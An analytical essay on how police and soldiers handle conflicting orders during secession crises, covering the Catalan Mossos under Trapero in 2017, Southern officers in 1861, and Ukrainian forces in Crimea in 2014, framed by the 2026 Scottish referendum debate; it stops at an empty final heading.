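An agreed referendum needs the consent of both governments, so the central government can block one by refusing. Successive prime ministers have refused Scotland a second vote since 2017. When Andy Burnham took office in July 2026, he told First Minister John Swinney that independence was "off limits", according to the Morning Star's *'Independence is off limits,' Burnham tells Swinney* (2026). On 9 September he seemed to soften, suggesting in the Commons that a referendum could follow if public opinion showed demand for one (Hughes, 2026, *Burnham sets out conditions for second Scottish independence referendum*). Swinney promptly wrote to ask for talks on a legal mechanism (Bussey, 2026, *Scottish FM presses Burnham for talks on 'agreed legal mechanism' for indyref2*).

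Five days later, on 14 September, Swinney met his Welsh and Northern Irish counterparts, Rhun ap Iorwerth and Michelle O'Neill, in Cardiff. The three leaders and Mary Lou McDonald, president of O'Neill's party, Sinn Féin, signed a memorandum calling on the UK government to plan for and facilitate constitutional change in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. Burnham's spokesperson replied that the government would concentrate on household finances "rather than engaging in constitutional debates or further referendums" (Zhao and Neild, 2026, *Cardiff pact adds pressure on British Labour gov't*).

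The memorandum gave officials in Edinburgh, Cardiff and Belfast no new instructions. Nyatanga (2026), in *When Is a First Minister Not a First Minister?*, notes that all four politicians signed as party leaders, so the commitments bind their parties but not their governments.

*When IndyRef2 is a question of law* (McWilliam, 2026) contrasts Scotland with Northern Ireland, which has a statutory route out of the UK. Under the Northern Ireland Act 1998, a UK minister must call a vote on Irish unity if a majority for it seems likely. McWilliam objects that a Scottish right to decide depends on what the current prime minister says. This is a good objection, but Northern Ireland's route also depends on a minister's judgment of what seems likely, and in 2020 Northern Ireland's Court of Appeal declined to make ministers publish their criteria.

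Defenders of the existing arrangement can reply that a refusal, fair or not, leaves it clear who holds legal authority. When the UK government refused a vote in 2022 and the Supreme Court ruled that the Scottish Parliament could not legislate for one without its consent, Scottish ministers dropped their bill. Police officers never had to choose between conflicting orders from ministers to open and close polling stations. Supporters of independence did not get a vote they believed they were entitled to, but employees of both governments could still tell which orders were lawful.

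That reply depends heavily on the region's restraint. Scottish ministers stopped because they accepted the court's authority and wanted any future independence to be lawful. If the central state refuses indefinitely, their successors will have less reason to stop. The law was equally clear in Catalonia in 2017 after Spain refused a referendum, but the Catalan government held one anyway, and the regional police had to decide what to do about the polling stations.

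## What did the Catalan police do with conflicting orders in 2017?

The Mossos d'Esquadra, Catalonia's own police, had almost 17,000 officers in 2017 and did most of the region's everyday policing. Spain's two national forces, the National Police and the Civil Guard, had a smaller presence there. That September, Spanish courts and prosecutors ordered the Mossos to stop a referendum that the ministers in charge of the force were organising.

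### Two lines of command

The Mossos belonged administratively to the Catalan interior department. Its minister, Joaquim Forn, and his director general of police, Pere Soler, oversaw budgets, overtime and senior appointments, and the Catalan president, Carles Puigdemont, held supreme command by statute. In criminal matters, the same officers acted as judicial police under judges and prosecutors. Major Josep Lluís Trapero, the force's most senior officer, answered to both. A prosecutor could tell him to seize ballot boxes, but he needed the department to approve overtime for the officers who would do it.

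Catalan leaders had anticipated the problem of conflicting orders. An August 2016 entry in a notebook that police later seized from a senior Catalan official's home contains the question of whom the Catalan police would obey. Puigdemont had a colleague sound out Trapero, who replied that there was only one legality. By November the notebook recorded what was apparently Puigdemont's own conclusion, that the Mossos would always do what judges told them and the interior department would give no orders. These entries appear in the Audiencia Nacional's *Sentencia 20/2020* (2020), the judgment of the Spanish criminal court that tried Trapero. The judgment is also the fullest account of what his force did.

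Trapero did not receive equally explicit orders from both sides. Courts and prosecutors sent him written instructions. The Catalan referendum law conflicted with these, and his superiors plainly wanted the vote to happen, but they left him to work out what that meant for the police.

### Seven instructions in three weeks

In the three weeks after the Constitutional Court suspended the referendum, the chief prosecutor of Catalonia sent the police a series of numbered instructions, until a judge took over.

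| Date | Source | What it required | What the Mossos did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 September | Constitutional Court | Block any attempt to evade the suspension, or face possible prosecution | Trapero and his two deputies received the order personally |
| 12 September | Prosecutor, Instruction 2 | Report preparations for the vote; seize ballot boxes, forms and publicity | Sent prosecutors 172 reports |
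| 14 September | Prosecutor, Instruction 3 | Write a plan to prevent the vote | Delivered one on 21 September; two days later the prosecutor called it insufficient |
| 22 September | Prosecutor, Instruction 4 | Accept coordination by an Interior Ministry official | Trapero objected in writing and sent a deputy to the meetings |
| 25 September | Prosecutor, Instruction 5 | Visit 2,315 polling places and identify whoever was in charge | Visited 2,223 in three days |
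| 26 September | Prosecutor, Instruction 6 | Seal the polling places before 30 September and prevent voting within 100 metres | Trapero asked what to do about private buildings and essential services; the judge's order then replaced the instruction |
| 27 September | Investigating judge, High Court of Justice of Catalonia | Keep public buildings from being used for the vote | Issued guidelines to all officers on 29 September |

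Trapero openly resisted only the fourth of these. The coordinator was Diego Pérez de los Cobos, a Civil Guard colonel at the Interior Ministry in Madrid, and Trapero argued that the law already provided a joint board for coordinating the forces. Forn's department went further and told the press that the Mossos would not accept the colonel. The same day, Trapero's command contradicted its own minister in a published note. It denied that the state was taking over the force and promised to keep obeying judges and prosecutors.

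The judge's order of 27 September went to all three police forces. Its aim was to stop the referendum without affecting "la normal convivencia ciudadana" (normal civic life). *Convivencia* means people living together peacefully, which is broader than the absence of riots. Until 1 October, police were to keep public buildings from being used to prepare the vote. On the day, they were to keep those buildings from opening for the vote and close any that had opened. Where a building also housed a working public service, they were to close only the rooms used for voting. They were also to confiscate voting materials, including computers.

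When the judge handed the order to the three police chiefs, she told them to be prudent, patient and restrained. Trapero asked who would command the joint operation, and she added a reference to the statute that puts national commanders in charge of joint services. But the order did not say what officers should do if the only way to close a school was to drag families out of it.

### Two officers at each polling place

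Trapero settled that question in favour of restraint in his guidelines of 29 September. Uniformed officers were to go to every polling place before 6 a.m. on Sunday, tell anyone inside to leave, seize materials and close the building. If a crowd blocked them, they were to report its size and mood to a regional control room, which could send more officers or mediators. The central command would decide whether to send riot police. Officers could escort out people who resisted passively or open a path, but could not use batons unless somebody attacked an officer or someone else.

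At coordination meetings, the three forces agreed that two Mossos officers would go to each of 2,259 polling places and that riot police would wait out of sight until the Mossos asked for them. Trapero's deputy, Ferran López, said the national forces had about 6,000 riot police and the Mossos had 800. The Mossos assigned 7,850 officers to the operation, 700 more than first planned, and kept another 3,570 on essential duties.

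Supporters of the vote filled schools over the weekend with sports, meals and cultural events so that the buildings would already be open on Sunday. Mossos patrols visited 828 buildings on Friday and 1,983 on Saturday. They took names and told people to be out by 6 a.m., but generally did not clear the buildings. López told the court that by Saturday night almost all the schools were occupied.

On Sunday, most of the Mossos patrols arrived to find crowds of all ages, who closed ranks to keep them out. At 8.45 a.m. López emailed Pérez de los Cobos to ask for riot police at 233 polling places, but attached the wrong list and corrected it at 9.11. He got no reply. The Civil Guard had already started entering polling places at 8.25 on its own initiative. Pérez de los Cobos testified that he and the national commanders had decided at 8 a.m. to stop waiting for requests, because the Mossos patrols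 were doing nothing. López said this broke their agreement. An instruction from Madrid, which the Mossos' commanders had not seen, allowed the national forces to act alone if the Mossos' measures proved inadequate, and set 7.30 to 10 a.m. as the preferred time.

The numbers of closures come from the forces' own reports to the judge:

- **Mossos:** patrols kept 24 polling places from opening, and riot units ended voting at 110 more. Another 239 places that patrols had visited were never set up for voting, though it is hard to say how many of those the visits deterred.
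- **Civil Guard:** stopped voting at 49 places and failed to get into 15.
- **National Police:** stopped voting at 51.

The Mossos lowered their count of the polling places they had closed in a second report, after Trapero had the paperwork checked. Even so, they closed more than either national force, though they also had far more officers on the ground. The two national forces used force 60 times, by their own count. Together, the three forces closed about a tenth of the polling places.

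The Catalan government counted about 2.29 million votes, and no independent election authority supervised the count. According to Catalan News' *Trapero and former Catalan police leadership acquitted by Spain's National Court* (2020), the regional health department reported more than a thousand injured. Both figures come from the government that had called the vote.

### Trapero's warnings and the plan to arrest the president

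Trapero twice asked to see Puigdemont in the week before the vote. On 26 September he went with two senior commissioners and told the president that the police would carry out court orders. He also complained that ministers' statements were compromising the force's neutrality. Puigdemont replied that he had a mandate from parliament and would fulfil it.

On 28 September Trapero returned with four commissioners for a meeting that Forn and the vice-president, Oriol Junqueras, also attended. The police forecast that two million people would turn out, warned of serious clashes and asked the government to call off the vote. Puigdemont said he understood their position and told them to do what they thought was their duty. By the commissioners' account, Trapero said on his way out that he hoped there would be no tragedy on Sunday, and Puigdemont answered that if there was one, he would declare independence.

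Earlier that day both men had spoken at a meeting with the Spanish government. According to the minutes, Puigdemont said that the judicial police would carry out orders "with the criteria that we decide", while Trapero said that they would do so under the principles laid down by law. Both men promised that the police would obey the courts, but Puigdemont's wording would have let his government decide what that required.

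The Catalan parliament was due to vote on independence on 27 October. Three days earlier, Trapero told his two senior commissioners to prepare to arrest President Puigdemont, ministers and members of parliament if a judge ordered it. They listed the politicians, their bodyguards (who were also Mossos) and the officers who would make each arrest. After the declaration passed, Trapero wrote to the president of the High Court and the chief prosecutor to put himself at their disposal. His commanders waited in a control room until the early hours, but no order came. On 28 October, the Interior Ministry in Madrid dismissed him under direct rule.

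### Obedience, or the appearance of it?

Prosecutors charged Trapero with sedition, which in Spanish law then meant a public, tumultuous rising to obstruct the law or court orders. They asked for ten years in prison. Their alternative charge was disobedience, which carried a fine and a ban from office. They argued that the Mossos had served the separatist plan by standing aside and had "cynically pretended" to comply, Catalan News reported. On 21 October 2020 the Audiencia Nacional acquitted him by two votes to one, along with Soler and two other defendants.

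The two judges in the majority looked first for an agreement between Trapero and the political leaders, and found none. His phone records for the second half of September showed no calls with the organisers except on 20 September, when he needed one of them to help move a crowd. The judges also gave great weight to the arrest plan and the warnings to Puigdemont, because the prosecution's theory could not explain either.

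They also considered how Trapero acted when it was feasible to obey a court. On 19 September, about 300 protesters blocked a court official from searching a courier company in Terrassa. Mossos mediators talked to them for hours before Trapero authorised force and riot officers carried them away one by one. The search turned up 43,429 letters appointing citizens to staff polling stations, a serious loss to the organisers.

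The next day the Civil Guard searched the Catalan economy department in central Barcelona and left its cars, with rifles inside, at the front door. When the Mossos' riot commander arrived, he had eight officers available and a crowd had already surrounded the building. He advised against clearing it. The crowd later reached 40,000. The court official leading the search left around midnight, over a roof terrace and through the theatre next door. The Mossos charged after 1 a.m., once the crowd had shrunk to about 2,000 and officers had seen people reaching into a car. Over the two days, Trapero's force used coercion when it had enough officers to succeed and held back when it didn't, which roughly fits the idea of proportionate obedience.

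The majority held that on 1 October Trapero had to weigh the court order against people's safety, and did not have to prevent the vote at any cost. The judges called his choice "reasonable", while accepting that it might let an illegal referendum go ahead and that he could have used other tactics. They also pointed out that the Spanish government had not yet used its stronger constitutional powers, including direct rule. In their view, the police did not have to make up for that by using violence against families.

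The presiding judge, Espejel Jorquera (2020), disagreed in *Voto particular* and would have convicted Trapero and Soler of sedition. She described Trapero's conduct as "formal compliance" that concealed planned passivity. She thought the agreement with the leaders could have been tacit, and that he could have joined it late. She put most weight on the days before the vote, when the Mossos let people occupy the schools.

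Some of her points are hard to dismiss. Instruction 3 required the police to keep their plan secret, yet Trapero sent drafts and the final version to Forn, who was helping to organise the vote. The majority replied that Forn's department had to approve the money. That explains why Forn needed to know how many officers the plan would use, but it doesn't obviously explain why he needed the plan. Espejel Jorquera also noted that Trapero told the prosecutor on 25 September that he had enough officers, when internal reports were warning of unrest. At his trial he said that 7,800 officers could never have stopped 2.3 million voters and that all three forces together lacked the resources. (The majority's answer on the unrest was that the intelligence services of all three forces had agreed on 28 September to expect peaceful resistance.)

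The evidence strongly suggests that Trapero did not conspire with the government. He contradicted his minister in public and drew up a list for the president's arrest, which a conspirator would have had little reason to do.

It is harder to say whether his plan was a serious attempt to stop the vote. By Sunday morning it was probably too late for any plan to work, since even the national forces, which were willing to use batons, stopped voting at only 100 places. On Friday and Saturday, police could have locked many schools before the crowds grew, as Instruction 6 had required. But the judge's order replaced that instruction, didn't mention seals, and required police to leave other services in the buildings alone. Trapero chose the gentler of the order's possible readings, and he must have known that this made the vote more likely to go ahead.

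Under Spanish criminal law, police commit disobedience if they openly refuse an order, or if they are so persistently and obviously passive that it amounts to refusal, as when an official fails to do even the minimum. They do not have to choose the most effective reading of the order. The Catalan police did more than the minimum, since they filed 4,983 reports on their actions on the day and seized 423 ballot boxes. The acquittal therefore shows only that Trapero did not refuse the order, not that he did everything he could to carry it out.

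Some Mossos argued with national police at polling places or got in their way, and several faced criminal complaints. Trapero took two officers off duty that morning after seeing them on video sympathising with residents who were blocking the closure of a building. Mossos patrols also looked up the number plates of 120 unmarked National Police cars over a month, which prosecutors presented as spying. The judges found no order from Trapero to follow the other forces. But the court was examining his intentions, so its findings don't rule out that some of his officers had taken sides.

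The judge's order was lawful, and both the Mossos and the national police could say that they had followed it. The Mossos relied on the words about civic life, and the national forces on the instruction to close the buildings. When an order has two aims that may conflict and nobody has ranked them, a subordinate who achieves only one has not necessarily disobeyed, and the result alone doesn't show whether he was sincere. Better evidence is what he does when the order is easy to carry out, whether he asks for help or clearer instructions, and whom he tells about his plans. Trapero does well on the first two and less well on the third. The judge could have prevented much of this argument by saying which aim came first and how much force closing a school justified.

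### The politicians' trial and the amnesty

Spain's Supreme Court had already tried the political leaders. The Tribunal Supremo's *Sentencia núm. 459/2019* (2019) records that prosecutors sought convictions for rebellion, with 25 years in prison for Junqueras and 16 for Forn. In October 2019 the judges rejected the rebellion charge, which requires violence directed at a goal such as independence, and regarded the leaders' promise of independence as a mere daydream. They convicted 12 people (The Independent, *Spain court acquits Catalan police for role in secession bid*), nine of sedition, with sentences of nine to 13 years, and three of lesser offences. Junqueras received 13 years and Forn ten and a half.

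The minister therefore went to prison, while his police chief was later acquitted. The Supreme Court's reasoning helps reconcile the two results. It held that the leaders committed sedition by summoning crowds to make it impossible for the police to carry out the judge's order. If the crowds did make it impossible, the police's failure to carry out the order is weaker evidence that they were unwilling. The court also accepted that the Mossos' commanders had asked for the vote to be suspended and that Puigdemont's government had refused.

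Much of the punishment did not last. The Spanish government pardoned the nine prisoners in 2021 but left their bans from public office in place. Parliament abolished the crime of sedition in 2022 and passed an amnesty law in 2024. The Supreme Court refused to apply the amnesty to the misuse of public funds for the referendum, ruling that the leaders had gained a personal financial benefit. Catalan News' *Spanish Supreme Court rejects amnesty for Puigdemont after EU court ruling* (2026) reports that the court still held this position on 15 September 2026, even after a July ruling by the EU's Court of Justice.

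Three weeks later, on 6 October, the Constitutional Court upheld the amnesty by seven votes to five in the case of Dolors Bassa, a former Catalan minister (Catalan News' *Spain's Constitutional Court backs amnesty for Catalan leaders* (2026)). On 20 October the Supreme Court reluctantly applied the amnesty to Bassa, Junqueras and two others, which lifted their bans from office, but it accused the Constitutional Court of "unnecessary grandiloquence" and of encroaching on its powers (Catalan News' *Supreme Court grants amnesty to independence leaders Junqueras, Turull, Romeva, and Bassa* (2026)).

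Puigdemont left for Belgium in 2017 and never stood trial. On 23 November 2026 the Supreme Court closed the case against him and two former ministers, the last of the leaders still facing charges (Catalan News' *Amnesty for Puigdemont* (2026)). This left him legally free to return to Spain six days before a general election, according to Euronews' *El Supremo amnistía a Puigdemont y archiva su causa del 'procés'* (2026).

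The amnesty law also covers police officers accused of using excessive force at polling places on 1 October. Trapero didn't need the amnesty because he had been acquitted and prosecutors did not appeal. The Catalan government gave him back his command in November 2020. In 2024 a new Catalan government, led by Socialists who oppose independence, made him director general of police, the post Soler had held in 2017.

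## Why did officers change sides in the American South and Crimea?

Soldiers in a seceding region often have to choose an army, unlike the Catalan police in 2017, who kept the same employer whatever they thought of their orders. In 1861, Southern officers in the US forces chose between the Union and the Confederacy, the new state that eleven slaveholding states formed after Abraham Lincoln's election as president. In March 2014, Ukrainian officers in Crimea chose between Ukraine's forces, Russia's, and civilian life. The main difference was that most of the Americans could resign and go home before committing themselves, while the Ukrainians had to decide while Russian forces surrounded their bases.

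### Resigning from the US forces

Plante (2010), in *I Have the Honor to Tender the Resignation*, counts 286 officers who left the US Army in 1861 and entered Confederate service, a little over a quarter of the about 1,080 officers it had in June 1860. Bohnhoff (2024) gives 270 of the 1,108 serving on 1 January 1861. By Plante's figures, 22 percent of the officers who had graduated from West Point, the US military academy, went, compared with 40 percent of the rest. The other services lost similar shares, with 373 of 1,554 officers resigning from the navy and 19 of 63 from the marines.

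Only about 26 enlisted men joined the Confederacy. Privates signed up for five years and couldn't resign, so leaving early was desertion. Most enlisted men also had few ties to the South, because the army recruited heavily among immigrants and in Northern cities.

According to Bohnhoff, an officer who wanted to leave lawfully sent a resignation letter to his department commander, who forwarded it to the secretary of war for the president's approval. The officer was free to go once a letter of acceptance came back. Mail from New Mexico could take weeks, and many officers there left without waiting. According to the National Archives' *Lee was not alone*, some officers resigned only after accepting a commission from the Confederacy or their state. When Cadet John West of Georgia resigned from West Point in February 1861, the superintendent noticed a J. A. West on a newspaper list of the Georgia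 governor's new lieutenants. He couldn't prove it was the same man, and recommended accepting the resignation.

Many officers waited for their states to secede before resigning. When P. G. T. Beauregard of Louisiana was briefly West Point's superintendent in January 1861, a cadet from his state asked him whether to resign. "Watch me: and when I jump, you jump," he replied, according to HistoryNet. The secretary of war removed him within days. By the end of April, 65 of the academy's 68 Southern cadets had left, some because they refused to swear an oath of support for the Union (American Battlefield Trust's *US Military Academy, West Point, NY*).

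Robert E. Lee, a newly promoted colonel, resigned on 20 April, soon after Virginia voted to secede. His letter to the secretary of war gave no reason, but he wrote to the army's commander, Winfield Scott, that he never wished to draw his sword again "save in defence of my native State". Within days he was commanding Virginia's forces. Scott and George Thomas, who were also Virginians, stayed with the Union. Thomas became one of its most successful generals, and his sisters in Virginia cut him off. He never published his reasons for staying. His widow recalled that whenever he considered the question, his oath came first, while others have pointed out that she came from New York.

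Once the war began in April 1861, Washington stopped treating resignation as an ordinary right. When eight new West Point graduates tried to resign in May, the War Department dismissed them for resigning "in the face of the enemy", according to American Heritage. John Tattnall, a marine lieutenant on a ship with the African Squadron, submitted his resignation in October and again in November, but his captain refused it both times. When Tattnall wrote to the secretary of the navy, the secretary dismissed him and sent him under guard to a prison in Boston harbour, where he stayed until a prisoner exchange in January.

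### Who gave up the forts?

An officer who resigned properly did not take his command with him. Albert Sidney Johnston, who commanded the U.S. Army on the Pacific coast and later became a Confederate general, promised California's governor that he would hand over his department "intact" to his successor before resigning. HistoryNet contrasts him with General David Twiggs, who gave up his command in Texas to the secessionists.

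Most federal forts in the South had no real garrison to surrender. Georgia's troops took Fort Pulaski on 3 January 1861, more than two weeks before Georgia seceded, and found little more than a caretaker. Alabama seized Forts Morgan and Gaines and the Mount Vernon arsenal days before its own secession. By mid-February, state forces also held the arsenals at Charleston, Baton Rouge, Augusta and Little Rock. Louisiana took over the New Orleans mint at the end of January, and the mint's staff kept striking coins, first for the state and then for the Confederacy. Secessionists held the smaller mints at Dahlonega in Georgia and Charlotte in North Carolina by the end of April.

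Scott had urged President James Buchanan in October 1860 to garrison the Southern forts. Buchanan did little. Most of the army was on the western frontier, with only a few companies to spare. Buchanan also believed that states had no right to secede but that he had no power to force them to stay. Officers in the South therefore had to decide for themselves how far to go in defending their posts.

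Major Robert Anderson, a Kentuckian with a wife from Georgia, had fewer than 90 men at Fort Moultrie, which was badly exposed to attack by land. He was under instructions to avoid provoking anyone, but could move to a stronger position if he had real evidence that South Carolina meant to attack. On the night of 26 December, six days after the state seceded, he moved his men by boat to Fort Sumter in Charleston harbour. The secretary of war, John Floyd, complained that Anderson had acted without orders and wanted him withdrawn, but Buchanan let him stay. Anderson held Sumter until April, when Beauregard, his former pupil at West Point, bombarded it and started the war.

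Lieutenant Adam Slemmer did much the same at Pensacola in Florida. On 9 January he received an order to do his utmost to protect the harbour's forts. The next day, as Florida seceded, he moved about 80 soldiers and sailors to Fort Pickens, on an island. The commodore commanding the nearby navy yard surrendered it two days later. The Union held Fort Pickens for the entire war.

Twiggs, a Georgian, repeatedly asked Washington what he should do if Texas seceded, and Scott's headquarters left the decision to him. On 18 February, with armed Texan volunteers in San Antonio, he agreed to hand over every federal post in the state. Well over 2,000 soldiers were to march to the coast and leave Texas. Washington had already chosen a colonel to replace Twiggs, but the colonel arrived too late. The army dismissed Twiggs for treachery, and he became a Confederate general.

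Anderson and Twiggs both had Southern ties and loosely worded instructions. Anderson used his discretion to keep a fort, while Twiggs surrendered an entire department. The vague orders left each man more room to do what he already wanted.

### From Crimea's parliament to its barracks

Viktor Yanukovych, Ukraine's president, fled Kyiv on the night of 21 February 2014 after months of protest. His defence minister and Admiral Yuriy Ilyin, the chief of the general staff, went to Sevastopol, the main base of both the Ukrainian navy and Russia's Black Sea Fleet. The defence ministry then had no minister until 27 February, according to *Nam strzelać nie kazano…* (Skrukwa, 2021), a study of the loyalty crisis in Crimea's garrison.

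Early that morning, about 50 Russian special forces soldiers posing as a local militia seized the regional parliament in Simferopol. Security cameras filmed local police helping them in, according to *Lessons from Russia's Operations in Crimea and Eastern Ukraine* (Kofman, Migacheva and colleagues, 2017). That afternoon some deputies elected a new government under Sergei Aksyonov and called a referendum. The riot police and the anti-terrorist unit of the SBU, Ukraine's security service, refused to retake the building. Interior ministry troops formed a cordon, came under pressure from pro-Russian demonstrators and did nothing more. Igor Girkin, a Russian paramilitary leader, later said that armed men had to round up deputies for the official vote on joining Russia.

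Kyiv's security council met the next evening. Euromaidan Press' *Could Ukraine have fought off Crimean occupation* (2019) translates the transcript. The acting defence minister, Ihor Teniukh, said that at most 2,000 of the 15,000 troops in Crimea would obey an order to use weapons. He said he could gather about 5,000 combat-ready soldiers from the whole country, while Russia had 38,000 along the border. The acting president, Oleksandr Turchynov, proposed martial law and cast the only vote for it. The head of the SBU reported that the Americans and Germans were asking Ukraine not to start anything. Turchynov closed the meeting by ordering troops to use their weapons, under the existing regulations, if anyone stormed their bases.

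The navy's command was breaking down by then. On the same day, its acting commander, Serhiy Yeliseyev, and its chief of staff both reported to hospital. Rear Admiral Denys Berezovsky became commander on 1 March. He ordered every ship to sea at 1.55 p.m. but cancelled the order at 5 p.m., which gave the Russians time to block the harbour exits. That night he told Teniukh that he would not carry out "criminal orders". On 2 March he told the garrison to lock its weapons away, then swore allegiance to Crimea's new leaders on television. He vowed to obey Crimea's "commander-in-chief", meaning Aksyonov, who had told the navy to ignore Kyiv (International Business Times' *The Ukrainian Military*).

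Kyiv charged Berezovsky with treason and gave his post to Rear Admiral Serhiy Haiduk, as The Moscow Times' *Ukrainian Military Units Side With Pro-Russian Forces, Crimean Authorities Say* (2014) reported. Haiduk believed Berezovsky had behaved normally until that morning and changed his mind after talking to Ilyin, a former navy commander and the head of Russia's fleet. A general said Berezovsky had been wavering before he got the job. When Berezovsky came to naval headquarters on 3 March with armed men to take over the commander's office, the staff officers reaffirmed their oath and sang the national anthem.

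Local militiamen and Cossacks stood at the gates of the bases, with Russian soldiers without insignia some way behind them. The Russians cut telephone lines and, at some bases, the electricity. Kofman and colleagues estimate that Kyiv lost effective command of its units within about a week. The officers who came to negotiate were often old friends. Russian marines had used the Ukrainian marines' base in Kerch to prepare for joint Victory Day parades, and the Russian marines' commander was among the first to come to discuss surrender. On 14 March the Kerch marines beat the besieging soldiers 4–0 at football.

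Few units changed sides until Russia annexed Crimea on 18 March. Russian troops then demanded immediate surrender and stormed the bases that refused, mostly using stun grenades and firing into the air or through windows. A Ukrainian warrant officer, Serhiy Kokurin, was killed by gunfire in Simferopol. On 23 March, Kyiv decided to withdraw its forces. The Ukrainian flag was still flying over one marine battalion and two ships at the time.

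### How many changed sides?

Ukraine's defence ministry later gave a member of parliament a breakdown of who had reached the mainland, which UNIAN published in *Third of Ukraine troops choose to move to mainland after Crimea annexation*. UAWire's *Ukrainian Defense Ministry* reports that about 200 of the 1,619 staff of the SBU, Ukraine's security service, left.

| Group | In Crimea before the annexation | Reached the mainland | Share |
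|---|---|---|---|
| Officers of the armed forces | 4,637 | 1,649 | 36% |
| Other ranks | 8,831 | 2,342 | 27% |
| Armed forces in total | 13,468 | 3,991 | 30% |
| SBU | 1,619 | about 200 | 12% |

Not all of the 9,477 soldiers and sailors who never reached the mainland joined Russia. Russia's defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, said that 8,000 had stayed and applied to join the Russian army (The Moscow Times' *Russia Says All Ukrainian Servicemen Left Crimea* (2014)). If he was counting the same people, about 1,500 became civilians, but he had an obvious interest in reporting a high number. Colonel Serhiy Storozhenko, who took a Russian commission himself, said that of the 1,200 men in his 36th Brigade, 199 chose Ukraine, 300 retired and the rest chose Russia. Ukrainian officials have often treated retirement as defection. Ukrainian News Agency's *Defence Ministry* reports that 75 percent of the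 navy's personnel in Crimea defected, but this counts everyone except the roughly 25 percent who left for the mainland.

Sources also differ on whom they include. The Moscow Times' *With Russia Controlling Crimea, Ukrainian Army Allegiances Waver* (2014) reports about 18,800 besieged personnel, of whom 4,300 would go on serving Ukraine. The 18,800 may include interior troops and border guards. Skrukwa lists these separately, and adding them to the armed forces' 13,468 gives nearly 17,800. Teniukh's figure of 6,500 people leaving included soldiers' families. Part of a naval aviation brigade that had escaped to the mainland later resigned and returned to Crimea.

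Almost all of the police and security officers defected. Turchynov put the share at 99 percent of the local police and 90 percent of the SBU, according to UNIAN's *Ukrainian defectors in occupied Crimea sidelined, relocated*. Swierczek, who studied the SBU's collapse, says that Russia's security service recruited 1,400 SBU officers, which fits the numbers in the table. A later SBU chief spoke of more than 1,500 defectors, according to Ukrainian News Agency's *Hrytsak*. He must have been counting differently, since 1,500 and 200 add up to more people than worked there. Prosecutors' totals are lower because they have to name individuals. They had identified 9,000 defectors among nearly 18,600 law enforcement staff, according to UNIAN's *Ukraine prosecutors identify 9,000 turncoats among ex-Ukrainian law enforcers in Crimea*.

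### Home, property and classmates

The American case has good statistical evidence on individual choices. Guo, Jackson and Jia (2025), in *Comrades and Cause*, traced 1,638 men who graduated from West Point between 1820 and 1860, including many who had left the army by 1861. Of the 388 from slave states who fought in the war, 140 (36 percent) fought for the Union, compared with 92 percent of the 540 from free states.

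The 36 percent figure combines states that differed widely. In states where enslaved people made up more than a third of the population, only 11 percent of the graduates who fought chose the Union, compared with 48 percent in the other slave states. This second group includes Virginia, but also Kentucky, Maryland and other states that never seceded, so many of its Union officers did not have to fight against their own state.

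Property also divided men from the same state. An officer who personally owned slaves in 1860 was about 28 percentage points less likely to fight for the Union than a similar officer who did not. Guo and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by White, which found that graduates who had once worked with cash crops such as cotton or tobacco were more likely to join the Confederacy. Some officers who wrote of duty to their native state were also protecting wealth that depended on slavery.

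The paper mainly studies how classmates influenced which side officers chose. Congressmen nominated cadets to West Point, but some nominated nobody and some nominees failed the entrance exam, so the mix of Northerners and Southerners in a class varied from year to year more or less by chance. This makes it possible to separate the influence of friends from the tendency to choose friends who already agree. Having five or six more Northerners in a class of 40 raised a Southern cadet's chance of later fighting for the Union by about 5.4 percentage points.

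Guo and colleagues explain the pattern with a simple model. An officer joins the Union if

V − S + β(F − ½) + ε > 0

where V is the loyalty that the army and academy instil in everyone, S is his material or ideological stake in the Confederacy, F is the share of his class from free states, β is the strength of classmates' influence, and ε is everything else about him. If S is very large, no plausible change in F will tip the balance. If S is zero, he joins the Union anyway. Classmates should matter only to men near the tipping point, and that is what the data show. The effect was close to zero in the states with the most slavery and among slave owners, and largest in the middle group that included Virginia. It was also stronger among men who had served together in the war with Mexico.

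The same data count against the explanation that George Thomas chose the Union because his wife was from a free state. Southern graduates with a wife from a free state were about six percentage points more likely to choose the Union, but the estimate is too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

The sources cited here contain no comparable data on Crimea, but where the men came from explains a lot there too. About 80 percent of the garrison came from the peninsula. Lieutenant Colonel Dmytro Delyatytsky, who commanded the marines at Feodosia, said that his battalion split between locals, who stayed, and men from elsewhere, who left. The only unit that left complete, with all its weapons, was a paratroop company from Dnipropetrovsk that had been in Crimea for mountain training. Russian troops surrounded it like the others but let it go, probably because they did not see it as Crimean.

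Differences between ranks also suggest that local ties mattered. Almost no enlisted men followed their officers out of the US Army in 1861, but in Crimea enlisted soldiers were less likely than officers to stay with Ukraine. American privates mostly served far from home and had no families in the seceding states, whereas Crimea's contract soldiers often lived a short drive from their bases.

Officers' ties to home in Crimea were more practical than ethnic. Berezovsky, who changed sides, was a Ukrainian speaker from Kharkiv. Major Oleksiy Nikiforov, who led the minority of marines in Kerch that remained loyal to Ukraine, was an ethnic Russian from Kirov, and his unit had thought him a pro-Russian chauvinist. He later said that many colleagues stayed in Crimea because of their service flats, which a lieutenant could get after a year. One warrant officer from Kherson, on the mainland, told him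 he was staying because of his flat and his wife.

### What did the oath change?

Officers in both the American South and Crimea talked constantly about their oaths, but their words were a poor guide to which side they chose. On 3 March, the captain of the corvette *Ternopil* told the commander of Russia's Black Sea Fleet that he was Russian but had sworn an oath to Ukraine and would not betray it. He later joined the Russian navy, as did the commander of Ukraine's only submarine, who had promised to stand to the last man.

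Yeliseyev, the acting navy commander who went to hospital, had been more candid. When he applied to become deputy commander in 2006, the panel asked what he would do if Russia and Ukraine went to war. He said he would take early retirement, and he got the job. In 2014 he did resign, and then became deputy commander of Russia's Baltic Fleet, according to *Why Ukrainian forces gave up Crimea without a fight* (Polityuk and Zverev, 2017).

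An American officer could tell himself that an accepted resignation ended his obligation, so Lee's oath did not stop him from changing sides as long as he resigned first. In Crimea, some officers doubted that they owed anything to the people now giving orders. The head of the SBU told Ukraine's security council that many of them did not recognise the new government, which had replaced an elected president after a revolution.

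The oath seems to have mattered most in keeping people out of the other army. Kyiv Post's *The last Ukrainian flag flying* describes a marine named Mednova, born in Crimea, who said she considered herself Russian and could not abandon her parents and daughter. But she had given her oath to Ukraine and did not think she had the moral right to serve Russia, so she stayed with her family and did not join the Russian forces. A count based only on who reached the mainland would group her with Berezovsky, who did join the Russian side.

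### Pay, fear and the likely winner

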